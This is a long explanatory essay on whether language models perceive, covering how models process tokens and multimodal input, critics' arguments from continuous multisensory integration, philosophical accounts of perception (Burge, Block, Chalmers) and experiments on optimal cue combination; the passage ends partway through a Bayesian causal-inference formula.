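# Do language models perceive? Continuous input, multiple senses and representations of the world

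## The claim, and what a language model takes in

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what text comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such networks. Several neuroscientists, philosophers and computer scientists have argued that these systems do not perceive, or perceive only in an odd and limited way, because, unlike animals, they do not continuously combine sights, sounds, smells and bodily sensations into one understanding of their surroundings. Whether language models are conscious is a separate question, though much of the writing conflates the two.

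A person cooking hears the kettle, sees the steam, smells the toast starting to burn and feels the weight of the pan as she lifts it. She takes all of this in at once, and continues to do so as she moves about. *A Vision for Multisensory Intelligence* (Liang, 2026) describes ordinary human experience as a synthesis of language and the five senses. If the cook types "The kettle is whistling and the toast smells burnt" to a chatbot, the model receives the sentence but not the whistle or the smell. It computes a reply, sends it and stops. Even if the kitchen then fills with smoke, the model does nothing more until it receives another message.

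The sentence also captures very little of the scene. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, collect estimates that put the total input to the human senses near a billion bits per second, and the input from reading at 28 to 45 bits per second. These figures are rough and describe human readers (a model can take in a long document in seconds), but they give some idea of how much a written description of a kitchen leaves out.

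### From a typed sentence to a reply

Before text reaches a language model, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each one with a number. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. In *The difference between tokens and words*, Cook (2025) gives the example of "flugelhorn", which is split into four tokens, while "trumpet" is only one. Capitals and spaces can also change the token. In Cook's example, "world" in the middle of a sentence is token 1917, and "World" at the start of one is token 10343. OpenAI estimates that a token is about four characters of English text.

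Consider a short sentence with its end missing: "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The tokenizer probably turns it into ten tokens, one for each word and one for the colon. The network then exchanges each token for a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often dozens of them. In every layer a mechanism called attention lets the vector at each position draw on the vectors before it. By the upper layers, the numbers at the position of "is" depend on "capital", "state" and "Dallas" as well. From the last vector the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary,

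P(next token | all tokens so far),

and a sampling step picks one, usually a likely one. Here that is "Austin". One such run, from input to prediction, is a forward pass. The software adds the new token to the text and runs the network again, so a reply of three hundred tokens takes about three hundred passes.

Researchers at Anthropic traced this sentence through Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. According to a DeepLearning.AI news article, *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, the model first arrived at "Texas", a word that doesn't appear in the sentence, and then combined it with something like "name a capital" to reach "Austin". The researchers also checked that such intermediate steps affect the answer. With the prompt "the opposite of small is", they replaced the activity for "antonym" with the activity for "synonym", and the answer changed from "large"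 to "little". So a forward pass can involve more than a record of which word tends to follow "is".

The model learned during training that Dallas is in Texas, a fact the sentence does not include. In pretraining, developers have the network predict each next token in an enormous body of text and adjust its weights (the strengths of its internal connections) to reduce the error. Further training makes the model an assistant that follows instructions. When people use the model, its weights normally stay fixed, and anything new has to come through the context (the text and other material in the current exchange). Anthropic's *Glossary* compares the context to a working memory and distinguishes it from the training data.

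This difference matters for perception because if a model perceives anything, it does so through information in its context. A model can have stored knowledge that kettles whistle when water boils without ever receiving a signal from a kitchen, but it can learn that a particular kettle is whistling now only through its context.

The goal of training also does not settle what the network does afterwards. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2023) compares training with natural selection. Selection favours only fitness, yet it produced sight and flight because they increased fitness. Training that rewards only prediction might likewise produce inner models of the world, if such models help with prediction. Experiments are needed to find out whether it has.

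The transcript in the context is also all that connects the cook's second message to her first. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who connect their software to Claude, calls the interface "stateless" because the programmer sends the whole conversation again with each new message. The programmer can include earlier "replies" that Claude never wrote, and the model will continue from them. A newer option, still in testing, lets Anthropic's servers store the conversation, but it expires five minutes after the last request.

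### Images, sound and long-running agents

This describes a text-only language model. "A model only sees text" was a fair summary of the best-known chatbots at the start of 2023, but it is now out of date.

The guide for programmers includes a request with a picture attached, and Claude's reply describes a sunset with three birds, layered purple mountains and the sun's reflection in the water. Images, like text, reach the model as tokens of a kind. The picture and a one-line question come to 1,030 input tokens, compared with 12 for "Hello, Claude". Models have since begun to take in sound and video as well. Sminchisescu (2026), in *Generalist Open-World Temporal Perception*, a position paper that grew out of work at Google DeepMind, notes that current multimodal models can process long audio streams and videos and combine evidence from different parts of them. Other systems connect camera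 images to a robot's movements.

Many models now also run as agents, where a program calls the model in a loop instead of stopping after one reply. The model can output a command, such as to open a web page or click a button, and the program carries it out and adds the result, perhaps a screenshot, to the context for the next pass. Agents can run for hours without a human message, and Anthropic offers a separate service for such long-running tasks.

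A phone next to the stove, sending video and sound to a model, would give the model far more information about the kitchen than a typed sentence would. It still would not transmit smell or heat. Anyone who denies that models perceive has to say whether they also mean models that receive video and sound.

### Who makes the claim

The best-known statement of the claim is in *The feasibility of artificial consciousness through the lens of neuroscience*, by the neuroscientists Aru, Larkum and Shine (2023). They start from the *Umwelt*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the part of the world that a creature's senses can detect. Human eyes respond to light between about 380 and 740 nanometres and human ears to tones between 20 and 20,000 hertz. Honeybees see ultraviolet and some snakes detect infrared, so their Umwelten differ from the human one. Aru and colleagues write that a language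 model's Umwelt, if it has one, is "highly impoverished and limited to keystrokes". In the journal version, they call the models "text-centric" and the Umwelt of living things "multifaceted and integrated".

In the preprint, Aru and colleagues claim that a model's input differs from a human's more than a human's does from a bat's. In the journal version, they say more cautiously that there is no definite way to measure the difference, but that it is likely to be larger. In both versions, they grant that nothing prevents future models from having richer inputs, perhaps richer than ours. They add that more data would not by itself make a system conscious, and point out that a person in a flotation tank stays conscious with almost no sensory input. That may well be right, but it is a point about consciousness, not perception. If anything, the tank is a reason to keep the two questions separate,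 because the person stays conscious while perceiving almost nothing of their surroundings.

Farisco, Evers and Changeux (2024), in *Is artificial consciousness achievable?*, agree that the Umwelt of present models is very limited, but put more weight on the body. Language models lack "the multidimensional and multisensory representation of the world" that humans have through their bodies, they argue, which leaves the models open to limited and distorted knowledge. Their second objection concerns activity over time, since computers mostly work by input and output, whereas a brain is active even without stimulation and constantly tests guesses about the world against what comes in. Even jellyfish have spontaneously active nerve cells. They do not consider these limits permanent, and expect that robots, including those that use language models, could in principle provide an artificial kind of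 multimodal experience.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) make the harshest version of the claim in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They divide human judgment into seven stages and argue that language models go wrong at the first, the intake of sensory and social information. A model's input, they write, has "no gesture, no affective tone, no temporal continuity, no shared situation". They acknowledge that newer models accept images, audio and video, but call this access "fundamentally derivative" because such a model receives ready-made numerical encodings and does not explore anything with a body.

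One of their examples proves less than they want it to. They write that a model given only the transcript of a conversation may take the threat "say that again and see what happens" for a neutral remark, where a human in the room would hear the menace. But the human can also hear the speaker's voice and see their face. A fair comparison would give both the same material, either the transcript or the recording. The example shows that a transcript leaves out information, but not how well a model would use the voice if it had it.

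Two papers from 2026 extend the complaint to multimodal models. *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* contrasts the brain, which binds the senses together from early stages of processing onward, with AI systems, which mostly process each modality separately or merge them through a fixed alignment of their encodings. Sminchisescu focuses on time, arguing that to perceive events, a system has to maintain a state that tracks what is still there though hidden, what has changed and what remains unclear. A long context is not enough, because it is only a "bounded collection of supplied observations", while memory is what survives after those observations are gone. A model given video of a cook putting a pan in the oven might answer questions about it correctly while that footage is in its context. Sminchisescu asks what happens when the footage drops out and the pan is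 still in the oven.

### The argument in four steps

None of these authors sets the claim out premise by premise. Assembled from what they write, it goes like this:

1. Perceiving requires integrating several sources of information.
2. It requires doing so continuously.
3. Current language models do neither.
4. So they do not perceive, or do so only in a limited way.

This argument has a familiar form. Chalmers asks anyone who argues that language models are not conscious to name a feature X, show that the models lack X, and show that a system without X probably is not conscious. His list of candidates for X includes "senses and embodiment", and part of his reply is that multimodal models and robots already have some of both. The argument here is about perception instead of consciousness, and X is the continuous integration of several sources.

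The fourth step contains two conclusions that need different support. The stronger one is that language models do not perceive at all. It follows from two premises: a system must integrate several sources and work continuously in order to perceive, and language models do neither. Failing either requirement is enough to rule out perception, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must show, for each requirement, either that perception does not need it or that language models meet it.

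The weak conclusion, that models have an unusual or limited kind of perception, does not follow from these premises. If perception requires integration, a system without it does not perceive at all. To reach the weak conclusion, one has to soften the first two premises, for example to "perception in animals normally involves continuous integration", or treat both features as matters of degree. Even then, the argument shows only that what models do differs from what animals do, and one would need a separate argument to show that it counts as perception. A text-only model might also fail to perceive for a reason outside the four steps, such as the lack of any signal from its surroundings.

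The authors differ on which conclusion they support. Quattrociocchi and colleagues state the strong conclusion for text models, writing flatly that they "do not perceive environments", but come closer to the weak one in allowing multimodal models a derivative access. Aru and colleagues are closer to the weak conclusion, since they hedge with "if anything at all" and then describe a poor Umwelt. Farisco and colleagues are also closer to the weak conclusion.

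The first premise is a claim about perception in general, so counterexamples to it need not involve computers. Someone who wakes in the dark and smells smoke seems to perceive the smoke by one sense alone. A defender of the premise has to deny this or find several sources within that single sense. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which sorts the abilities that tests of AI should cover, lists multisensory integration separately, to be tested for each combination of modalities. According to the paper, touch and smell could be very useful to a system that helps with cooking, but how much they matter for intelligent behaviour remains unclear. This classification doesn't prove the premise false, but it does treat integration as a further ability that a perceiving system may or may not have.

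Whether the second premise is true depends on what "continuously" means, and the critics use the word differently. Quattrociocchi and colleagues mean continuous input, Farisco and colleagues mean brain activity that continues without input, and Sminchisescu means a state that outlasts the input. A model could have one of these and lack the others. Evidence about very brief glimpses, or about how brains sample the world over time, could support one reading without affecting the others.

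Only the third premise is about language models, and whether it is true depends on the model and the date. It is true of the chatbot that received the typed sentence. It is at least doubtful for the phone by the stove, which receives a continuous stream of both images and sound. But a model can receive two streams without integrating them. One way to test whether it integrates them is to make the streams conflict and see how the model weighs them, as Xie and Alanwar did with six models that take images and text.

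Some evidence bears directly on the conclusion, whether or not the premises are true. Sminchisescu warns that a fluent description of a scene may depend more on what such scenes usually contain than on the scene itself. If the cook covers the camera and the model keeps describing the same kitchen in the same confident detail, it was not perceiving the kitchen, no matter how many input streams it was receiving.

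## What makes a state perceptual

The verdict on the model with the covered camera relies on a rough working definition of perception. Under this definition, to perceive something is to form a state about how it is now, based on a signal that comes from it, and that state can be right or wrong. Philosophers who want more precision disagree about what to add. Their disagreement matters because the first two premises of the argument against language models are claims about what perception is. The first is that perceiving requires several sources, and the second is that it requires them continuously.

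### Perception and its neighbours

Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, imagine a man hunting for a scorpion. He looks under a stone and swings his net at what looks like one, but it is a plastic toy. Then a real scorpion stings him. His visual experience of the toy is inaccurate, but it makes no sense to ask whether his pain is accurate, even though it has a cause. This is roughly the difference between perceiving and merely sensing.

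Judgement is also distinct from perception, since the two can disagree about the same object. *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (Block, 2023) reproduces a drawing of two identical semicircles, one of which looks larger because it seems to lie partly behind another shape. Someone who has measured the semicircles judges that they are equal, but one still looks larger.

Memory can use the same parts of the visual system as sight but processes the information differently. In an experiment by Bloem and colleagues that Block describes, people saw a patterned disc and a ring around it, then turned a knob to match the contrast of one or the other. The disc and ring each made the other look fainter when they appeared together, but this effect vanished when they appeared a second apart and people had to hold them in memory.

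Unlike perception, mental imagery lacks a signal from what it represents. A person who wonders whether a sofa will fit through a doorway can picture it turning, and the picture may be right, but no turning sofa produced it.

The boundary between perception and conscious experience is the most disputed. In a technique called continuous flash suppression, experimenters show one eye a pattern of coloured patches that changes ten times a second, and the other eye a picture, such as a face. For up to ten seconds, viewers usually report seeing only the patches. Yet if the experimenters pair the unseen face with an electric shock, the viewers' skin begins to react to the face. They have registered the face in some way, but whether they have perceived it depends on the account of perception.

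### Constancy

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), the philosopher Tyler Burge characterizes perception as "objective sensory representation by the individual". *Debate on Unconscious Perception* (Phillips and Block, 2016) starts from the same phrase. "Objective" means that the state concerns things in the surroundings and how they are arranged. "By the individual" means that the state belongs to the whole animal, not just to a part of it, such as the system that steers its hand. The usual sign of this is that the animal can use the state to control what it does.

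Burge (2014), in *Reply to Block*, calls the first states of a sensory system registration. These states correlate with features of the environment and have the function of doing so, but they are neither accurate nor inaccurate. Perception begins with the constancies, which are capacities to represent the same property while the stimulation of the sense organ varies widely. Burge holds that constancies are "necessary as well as sufficient" for perceptual representation.

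Size constancy can be worked out in numbers. An object of height S at distance D fills a visual angle θ at the eye, where

S = 2 × D × tan(θ/2).

A kettle 24 centimetres tall spans a visual angle of about 13.7 degrees from one metre away and about 4.6 degrees from three metres, but it does not look as if it has shrunk. A salt cellar 8 centimetres tall also spans about 4.6 degrees from one metre away, so a system that responds only to the angle treats it and the far kettle alike. A system with size constancy also takes distance into account and arrives at a height of 8 centimetres for the salt cellar and 24 for the kettle.

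The same formula shows how such a system can be wrong. If it takes the kettle to be 1.5 metres away when it is 3, it calculates a height of 12 centimetres, which is false. The angle at the eye is 4.6 degrees whatever distance the system assumes, so the error is in its estimates of distance and height.

Frogs have this capacity. Early researchers found cells in the frog's retina that respond strongly to small dark moving spots, and nicknamed them bug detectors. Later work, which Adams and Maher recount, showed that frogs usually ignore a small spot on the retina when a large, distant object causes it, and that they do snap at a large spot when a small, near object causes it. They respond to the size of the thing. No one supposes that a frog does trigonometry. Burge's view is that automatic processes in the visual system favour the causes that are usual in the animal's environment over the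 many others that would produce the same stimulation. (How far this amounts to inference from prior expectations is a question for the discussion of pattern completion.)

Burge insists on accuracy because he thinks two older theories miss it. On the first, a state represents whatever causes it. A fossil thighbone carries information about the size of a dinosaur's thighbone in this sense, but the fossil cannot be wrong about the dinosaur. On the second, a state represents what it evolved to indicate, so a false alarm counts as an error. Shivering, for instance, indicates a fall in body temperature, and an animal that shivers without such a fall has malfunctioned. Burge replies that malfunction and inaccuracy are different failures. In the interview *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez, 2014), he says that the job of a perceptual state is "to get something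 right, not to get something done". A fast but inaccurate sensory system may serve an animal better than a slow, accurate one.

Adams and Maher doubt that constancies make a state perceptual. Shivering responds to something in the body and size constancy to something across the room, but both can misfire, and Adams and Maher see no reason why a more distant cause should turn a response into a representation. Burge thinks that a constancy separates how things are from how they merely appear. They reply that the image on the retina is not a mere appearance, because it is as real as the object seen. They also point out that a sphere casts an image of the same shape from every angle, so a shape constancy has no variation to overcome, yet seeing a sphere is surely as much perception as seeing a cube.

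The sphere example is not very damaging, because a constancy is a capacity, and an animal can exercise its capacity to see shapes on an easy case. Their more serious objection compares a constancy mechanism to a window that ought to be shut. The window cannot shut itself, so the standard comes from people. They argue that the same is true of the mechanism, because it cannot by itself change what it does when it gets something wrong. They allow that its outputs may have accuracy conditions as part of a larger system. That brings them closer to Burge than they suggest, since his phrase "by the individual" already places the mechanism inside an animal that uses its results.

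### Marks that separate seeing from thinking

Burge is mainly concerned here with the lower border of perception, where it meets sensing. Ned Block's book is about the upper border, where it meets thought. Block collects marks that correctly separate clear cases of perception from clear cases of thought, then applies them to the unclear cases.

He relies most on adaptation as a mark of perception. After staring at a waterfall, people see the rocks beside it drift upwards, because exposure to one direction of motion makes their visual systems less sensitive to it. Thought does not adapt in this way, so thinking about prime numbers for a minute does not make the next number seem less prime.

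Block applies the test to a hard case from hearing. If a cough or a burst of noise replaces one sound in a word, such as the "s" in "legislature", listeners report hearing the whole word with a noise in the background. They might hear the missing sound, or they might only judge that it was there. The psychologist Arthur Samuel used adaptation to find out. After hearing many words with a "d" in them, such as "academic" and "armadillo", people classified ambiguous sounds as "b" more often than before. When Samuel replaced every "d" with noise, he got a smaller shift in the same direction. This suggests that listeners heard the missing sound, since it adapted them much as a real one did. Whole words had no such effect. The real word "gift" shifted people's hearing no more than the made-up "giss". On this evidence, people hear the sounds of speech and recognize spoken words in a further step.

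Rivalry occurs when one stimulus, or a pair of them, supports two incompatible readings. A line drawing of a cube seems to face first one way and then the other. If one eye receives a face and the other a house, the viewer sees a face for a few seconds, then a house, then the face again, with only brief mixtures in between. The switches are inevitable, but their timing is unpredictable. Measurements of turning and brain activity show a similar alternation in fruit flies, which Block notes "are not known for cognition". Unlike a person torn between two opinions, the visual system cannot settle on a mixture.

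The third mark is pop-out. People notice a red dot among blue ones at once, and adding more blue dots hardly slows the search. The same is true of pigeons when the target looks very different from the rest. A prime number among other numbers does not pop out, even for people who know their primes.

Block concedes that his argument is circular, since the case for each mark appeals to the others. He thinks the circle is harmless because the marks agree with one another and with the cases that no one disputes. Burge cautions that adaptation shows that something perceptual has changed, but not how much of the result is perceptual. If staring at angry faces makes a neutral face look fearful, the aftereffect might belong entirely to the shapes of mouths and eyebrows, with the label "fearful" applied afterwards, outside the visual system. Anything that depends on adapted shapes will seem to adapt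 along with them.

Block thinks perception is fundamentally a kind of representation. It has a picture-like or "iconic" format, does not use concepts, and does not have the structure of a statement that could serve as a premise. Perception does not consist in any of the marks, and he can imagine a robot whose perceptions are slow and show no adaptation or pop-out. His best evidence that perception does not use concepts comes from babies. They prefer some colours to others and tire of looking at the same one, so they presumably see colours. But when a disc and a triangle have gone behind a screen, and the screen rises to reveal that one has changed, one-year-olds look longer if its shape has changed but not if its colour has. Even at that age, they seem to see colours without using them to work out what to expect.

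According to Block, these three properties are necessary for perception but not sufficient, because hallucinations have them too and are not perception. He writes that the function of perception is to provide information about what is happening nearby now, which he calls "news".

### Three strands of sensing

Chalmers (2023), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, asks whether a being could think without ever having had senses, so he needs to say what would count as having them. He finds three elements in the ordinary notion. Senses provide input from the outside world, involve a rich kind of experience, and involve analog or iconic representation, which varies by degrees as the thing represented does, or has something of the layout of a picture.

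Ordinary sight has all three, but each can be missing. Mental images need no input, unconscious perception involves no experience, and a digital sensor need not use an analog format. Chalmers then stipulates that any one of the three is enough for sensing. He chooses this broad definition because he wants to show that thought does not require sensing, and a narrow definition would make that too easy. His definition is therefore not meant as a rival theory of perception. It is still useful, because disputes about whether a machine "senses" often depend on which of the three the speaker has in mind.

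### Light meters, thermometers and face detectors

A photographer's light meter takes in light and gives a reading. It senses by Chalmers's rule, because it has input from outside, and if it has a needle, it also has an analog format. By Burge's standard it only registers. A meter that measures reflected light can give the same reading for a white wall in shade and a dark wall in sun, so it does not represent how pale the wall is. When people say a meter is wrong, they are applying their own standard to it, as they do with the window. Block's marks help little here, because he designed them to separate perception from thought, and nobody claims that a light meter thinks.

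A digital thermometer also has input without experience, but it lacks an analog format, at least in its display, which jumps from 20.1 to 20.2. For Chalmers, the input is enough to make its state perceptual. For Burge, the thermometer only registers the temperature of its own probe. In direct sunlight, the probe gets hotter than the air, and the display shows the probe's temperature.

Now suppose an engineer adds a sunlight sensor and a correction, so that the display shows the air temperature in both sun and shade. The device then tracks something beyond the probe even as the probe's own state varies. If constancies are sufficient for perception, the improved thermometer perceives the air temperature, which few people would accept. Burge's best answer is that the thermometer fails the other half of his definition, because it is not an individual that does anything with its readings. The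 case suggests that this half matters more than the emphasis on constancies implies, and it lends some support to Adams and Maher's complaint that a constancy mechanism alone is not enough.

The face detector in a phone camera is a harder case. It keeps a box around a face as the face comes closer, turns or moves into shadow. That looks like a constancy, because the detector gives one response to very different patterns of light. It also boxes faces on posters, but that does not disqualify it, since perceivers make mistakes too. A more serious doubt is whether it responds to faces as things in the room or to a family of patterns in the image. The box grows as the face approaches, and a detector that works on single images may have no estimate of the face's size or distance. Even with such an estimate, the question about the individual would remain.

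Block's account raises the question of format. He describes a robot whose cameras output statements about the properties of pixels, from which it infers what is in front of it. Block writes that this robot would go straight from sensors to thought "without perception". A detector whose only output is the label "face" and four coordinates resembles it. But many detectors keep an image-like layout in their inner stages and produce the label only at the end, and those stages might count as iconic. Block is less sure of his claims about robots than of those about animals. A detector that treats each frame afresh will show no adaptation, but Block would not count that against it, since he is willing to call a slow robot that does not adapt a perceiver. For Chalmers, the case poses no difficulty, because the camera has input and therefore senses.

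### Blindsight and dreams

Damage to the primary visual cortex can leave people blind in part of their visual field. Some of them have blindsight, which means they deny seeing anything there, but when made to guess where a light is or which way it is moving, they are right far more often than chance. Under Chalmers's rule, blindsight is sensing because there is input, whether or not there is experience. Burge counts it as perception without consciousness because it guides action and involves constancies of motion, location and size.

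Phillips and Block disagree about such cases, and Phillips uses Burge's own standard to challenge the claim that people with blindsight perceive. As late as 2002 Lawrence Weiskrantz, a leading researcher on blindsight, knew of no study that had examined any visual constancy in these patients. Later evidence suggests that they may lack such constancies. Alexander and Cowey found that two patients could locate things only by sharp edges in brightness and sudden changes. Another patient matched colours purely by wavelength, so he lacked even basic colour constancy. If that is typical, then by Burge's standard people with blindsight register light without perceiving. The evidence comes from very few patients, and it counts against Burge's verdict on blindsight more than against his account of perception.

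Phillips also doubts that blindsight is unconscious. He draws on signal detection theory, which separates a person's sensitivity to a stimulus from their readiness to report it. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average sensory response with the stimulus and without it, in standard deviations. The criterion is the level the response has to reach before the person reports seeing something. Suppose that d′ is 1.5 and that a cautious person sets the criterion at 2.5 standard deviations above the no-stimulus average. When the stimulus is present, the response reaches the criterion on about 16 per cent of trials, so the person denies seeing it on the other 84 per cent. If the experimenter instead asks which of two moments contained the stimulus, the person can choose the one with the stronger response and will be right about 86 per cent of the time. This pattern looks like blindsight,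 but the person could have faint conscious vision and be cautious about reporting it.

In *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, Michel and Lau grant that this explains some studies and that some patients keep some awareness of some stimuli. They reply that in other cases awareness is clearly worse than the patient's visual sensitivity would predict, and that a shift in the criterion can itself be part of perception. The question remains open, and Block prefers to base the case for unconscious perception on evidence from people without brain damage.

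His favourite evidence comes from continuous flash suppression, in which a flashing pattern shown to one eye hides a picture shown to the other. Mudrik and colleagues used it to hide photographs of ordinary scenes and of odd ones, such as a basketball game with a watermelon for a ball. Viewers became aware of the odd scenes sooner, which suggests that their visual systems had related the objects to their settings before the viewers were aware of them. Phillips answers that some pictures may be easier to spot once they begin to emerge. Mudrik's team had tried to rule this out by showing both eyes the pictures blended into the flashing pattern. The odd pictures had no advantage in that condition, but Phillips thinks the two conditions differ too much for a fair comparison.

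In a colour experiment by Norman, Akins and Kentridge, people named the colour of a patch about 25 milliseconds faster if an earlier patch had the same surface colour under different lighting, even when they could not detect the earlier patch. This is constancy without awareness, but Phillips argues that nothing shows the representation belonged to the person, since faster processing inside the visual system would explain the result. The patient who matched colours by wavelength made the choices himself, but without constancy. Burge needs a single unconscious state that both involves a constancy and belongs to the person, and neither experiment supplies one.

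If perception had to be conscious, we would need to settle whether a language model is conscious before we could settle whether it perceives. In *Unconscious Perception Reconsidered*, Phillips calls this requirement "the traditional thesis" and argues that its critics have been too quick to drop it, though he does not claim to have restored it. For now it is reasonable to treat the two questions separately, though some philosophers would not.

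A vivid dream is an experience that occurs largely without sensory input. A dreamer who sees a flood in the kitchen has a rich and perhaps picture-like experience, so the dream counts as sensing by Chalmers's rule that any one strand is enough. That result is hard to square with his description of imagery, elsewhere in the same paper, as only "quasi-sensory". Burge sets aside perceptual imagination, including dreaming. Block's treatment of hallucination extends naturally to dreams, which can have the format of perception without providing new information about the world. Under the working definition, the dreamer isn't perceiving a flood either, because no signal from a flood is producing the experience. The definition is harder to apply when an alarm clock rings and the dreamer hears a church bell. The clock's signal has produced a state that is wrong about its source, so the dreamer may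 have misperceived the clock.

### What the accounts require

None of these accounts requires a perceiver to have more than one sense. Burge holds that each perceptual state belongs to a single modality, such as vision or touch, though the other senses may influence it. He allows for an animal that sees only lightness or colour. Block notes that perception is often multimodal, but his evidence comes almost entirely from vision, and his account doesn't rule out perception in a creature with one sense.

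Someone who defends premise (1) could weaken it to require only several sources of information within one sense. Size constancy gives this some support, since the visual system has to combine the angle an object takes up at the eye with some information about its distance. But a visual system can sometimes use an assumption in place of a measurement. Someone who walks round a square table sees one unchanging shape partly because tables rarely change shape, and the visual system discounts the possibility that this one is doing so. Constancy requires the system to go beyond the raw stimulation, and a second source of information is only one way to do that.

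Premise (2) has slightly more support. Burge writes that perception always comes with short-term perceptual memory and anticipation, and that an animal with any of the three has all of them. This supports the idea that a perceiver keeps track of things over time, as Sminchisescu demands of models that watch video. But it doesn't show that the input must keep arriving, and Burge is describing animals. Block's "news" has to be current, but a single glance can provide it. Accounts that make action part of perceiving would support the premise more strongly, and they belong with the discussion of the different meanings of "continuous".

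| Account | Several senses? | Ongoing input? | Action? | Consciousness? | Support for premises (1) and (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burge: constancies, in a state that belongs to the individual | No | No, but perceiving animals also have short-term memory and anticipation | The individual must have the state, typically by being able to use it in controlling action | No | (1): none for several senses, some for several cues within one sense. (2): some for a state that outlasts the input, none for unbroken input |
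| Block: iconic, without concepts or statements, and about what is nearby now | No | No | No, though guiding action is evidence that the state is the animal's own | No | None for either |
| Chalmers: input, experience or an analog or iconic format | No | No, and even a single input is optional | No | Sufficient but not necessary | None for either |
| Traditional thesis, as Phillips describes it: perception is essentially conscious | No | No | No | Yes | None for either |

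## Combining several senses, and whether perception needs it

Burge, Block and Chalmers all allow for a perceiver with only one sense, but people have several and combine them. Someone who picks up a wooden block sees its height and also feels it between finger and thumb. Psychologists call each piece of evidence about a property a cue. Integration is the process that combines several cues into one estimate of that property. According to premise (1), perception requires integration.

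Ernst (2006) names two benefits of combining senses. If one sense fails, another can take over, as when the cook finds the block by touch after the lights go out. If both senses work, the combined estimate can be more reliable than either one alone. How much more reliable it is depends on how much weight each cue gets.

### A rule for combining two cues

Suppose the block looks 55 millimetres tall and feels 50 millimetres tall. Neither estimate is exact. If the cook measured the same block by eye many times, her estimates would scatter around the true height with some standard deviation σ_V, and her estimates by touch would scatter with a standard deviation σ_H (H for "haptic", the technical term for active touch). A weighted average of one estimate of each kind is

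S = w × S_V + (1 − w) × S_H.

If the errors of the two senses are independent, the variance of this average is

σ² = w² × σ_V² + (1 − w)² × σ_H².

The best weight is the one that makes σ² as small as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives w × σ_V² = (1 − w) × σ_H², and therefore

w = (1/σ_V²) / (1/σ_V² + 1/σ_H²).

So each cue gets a weight in proportion to one over its variance. Putting this weight back into the formula for σ² gives

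1/σ² = 1/σ_V² + 1/σ_H².

Since the right-hand side is larger than either of its terms, the combined variance is always smaller than the variance of either cue.

If the standard deviation is 1 millimetre for sight and 2 for touch, the variances are 1 and 4, and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The combined estimate is 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 50 = 54 millimetres, with a variance of 0.8 and a standard deviation of about 0.89. A plain average of the two cues would have a standard deviation of about 1.12, so the cook would get a more precise estimate from sight alone than from weighting both cues equally. The gain from combining cues is largest when both are equally good, in which case the standard deviation falls by a factor of √2, or about 1.41.

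### Sight with touch, and sight with sound

Ernst and Banks (2002) tested whether people follow this rule. Four volunteers looked at a simulated raised bar, about 55 millimetres high, while holding it between thumb and index finger. They saw a three-dimensional image of the bar in a mirror that hid their hand, and two motorized devices pushed back against the finger and thumb where its surfaces should have been. The experimenters could therefore make the seen and felt heights differ by up to 6 millimetres. They could also make sight less reliable by scattering the depths of the dots that made up the image.

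They first tested each sense alone, measuring how much taller a second bar had to be for people to pick it as the taller one 84 per cent of the time. The difference had to be about 8.5 per cent of the bar's height by touch. It had to be about 4 per cent by sight with a clear image and 20 per cent with the noisiest one. From these figures, the rule predicts a weight for sight of about 0.82 with the clear image and 0.15 with the noisiest.

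When the volunteers used both senses, their judgements came close to the predictions. Sight dominated when the image was clear, while touch dominated when it was very noisy. The volunteers could also detect smaller differences in height than with either sense alone, and the improvement was about as large as the rule predicts. None of them noticed that the seen and felt heights differed. The amount of noise changed at random from one trial to the next, so their brains must have adjusted the weights within the one second that each bar was shown.

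This doesn't mean that the brain calculates variances. Ernst and Banks sketch a simpler mechanism, in which each of many nerve cells responds most strongly to one height and less to others. A clear image produces a narrow peak of activity across the visual cells, and a noisy image a broad one. If the brain multiplies the visual pattern by the pattern from touch, the resulting peak lies closer to the narrower of the two. The weights then follow from the shapes of the patterns, and nothing has to represent them separately. (Whether models that take in both images and text weight their inputs like this is a question for the experiments on those models.)

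A similar rule explains ventriloquism, in which the voice seems to come from the puppet's mouth. Psychologists used to say that vision "captures" sound. Alais and Burr (2004), in *The Ventriloquist Effect Results from Near-Optimal Bimodal Integration*, showed that sound can also capture vision. They projected brief blobs of light onto a screen and played clicks that seemed to come from various directions. In some trials they shifted the blob and the click the same few degrees in opposite directions. They asked people to imagine each blob and click as a ball hitting the screen, and to judge which of two hits was further to the left.

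People located the sharpest blobs to within about 1 degree, the most blurred ones to within about 20, and the clicks to within about 6. When a sharp blob was paired with a click, the event seemed to happen close to the blob. With the most blurred blob it seemed to happen close to the click, and with a moderately blurred one, about midway between the two.

A person who relied on sight in some trials and on hearing in others would also give answers that were midway on average, but would be no more precise than with one sense, so precision is the more demanding test. Alais and Burr tested precision in six people, using blobs that were about as hard to locate as the clicks. People were more precise with both senses than the average of the two alone by a factor of 1.425, close to the 1.414 that the rule predicts. The effect is small compared with the measurement error, and only two of the six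 people showed it clearly in their individual results. Sight became worse than hearing only with a blur of around 60 degrees, partly because the clicks were much harder to locate than ordinary sounds. Another team used visual noise instead of blur, asked about distance, and found that vision dominated more than the rule predicts.

### When two cues belong together

The rule assumes that both cues come from the same thing. This is a little doubtful in the cook's case, because with her standard deviations, a gap of 5 millimetres or more would arise by chance only about one time in forty. If she is looking at one block and holding another, 54 millimetres isn't the height of either block.

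Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, added this uncertainty to the theory. Let p be the probability, before any cue arrives, that a sight and a sound have one source. By Bayes' rule, the probability once both cues have arrived is

P(one source | cues) = p × P(cues | one source) / [p × P(cues | one source) + (1 − p) × P(cues | two sources)].

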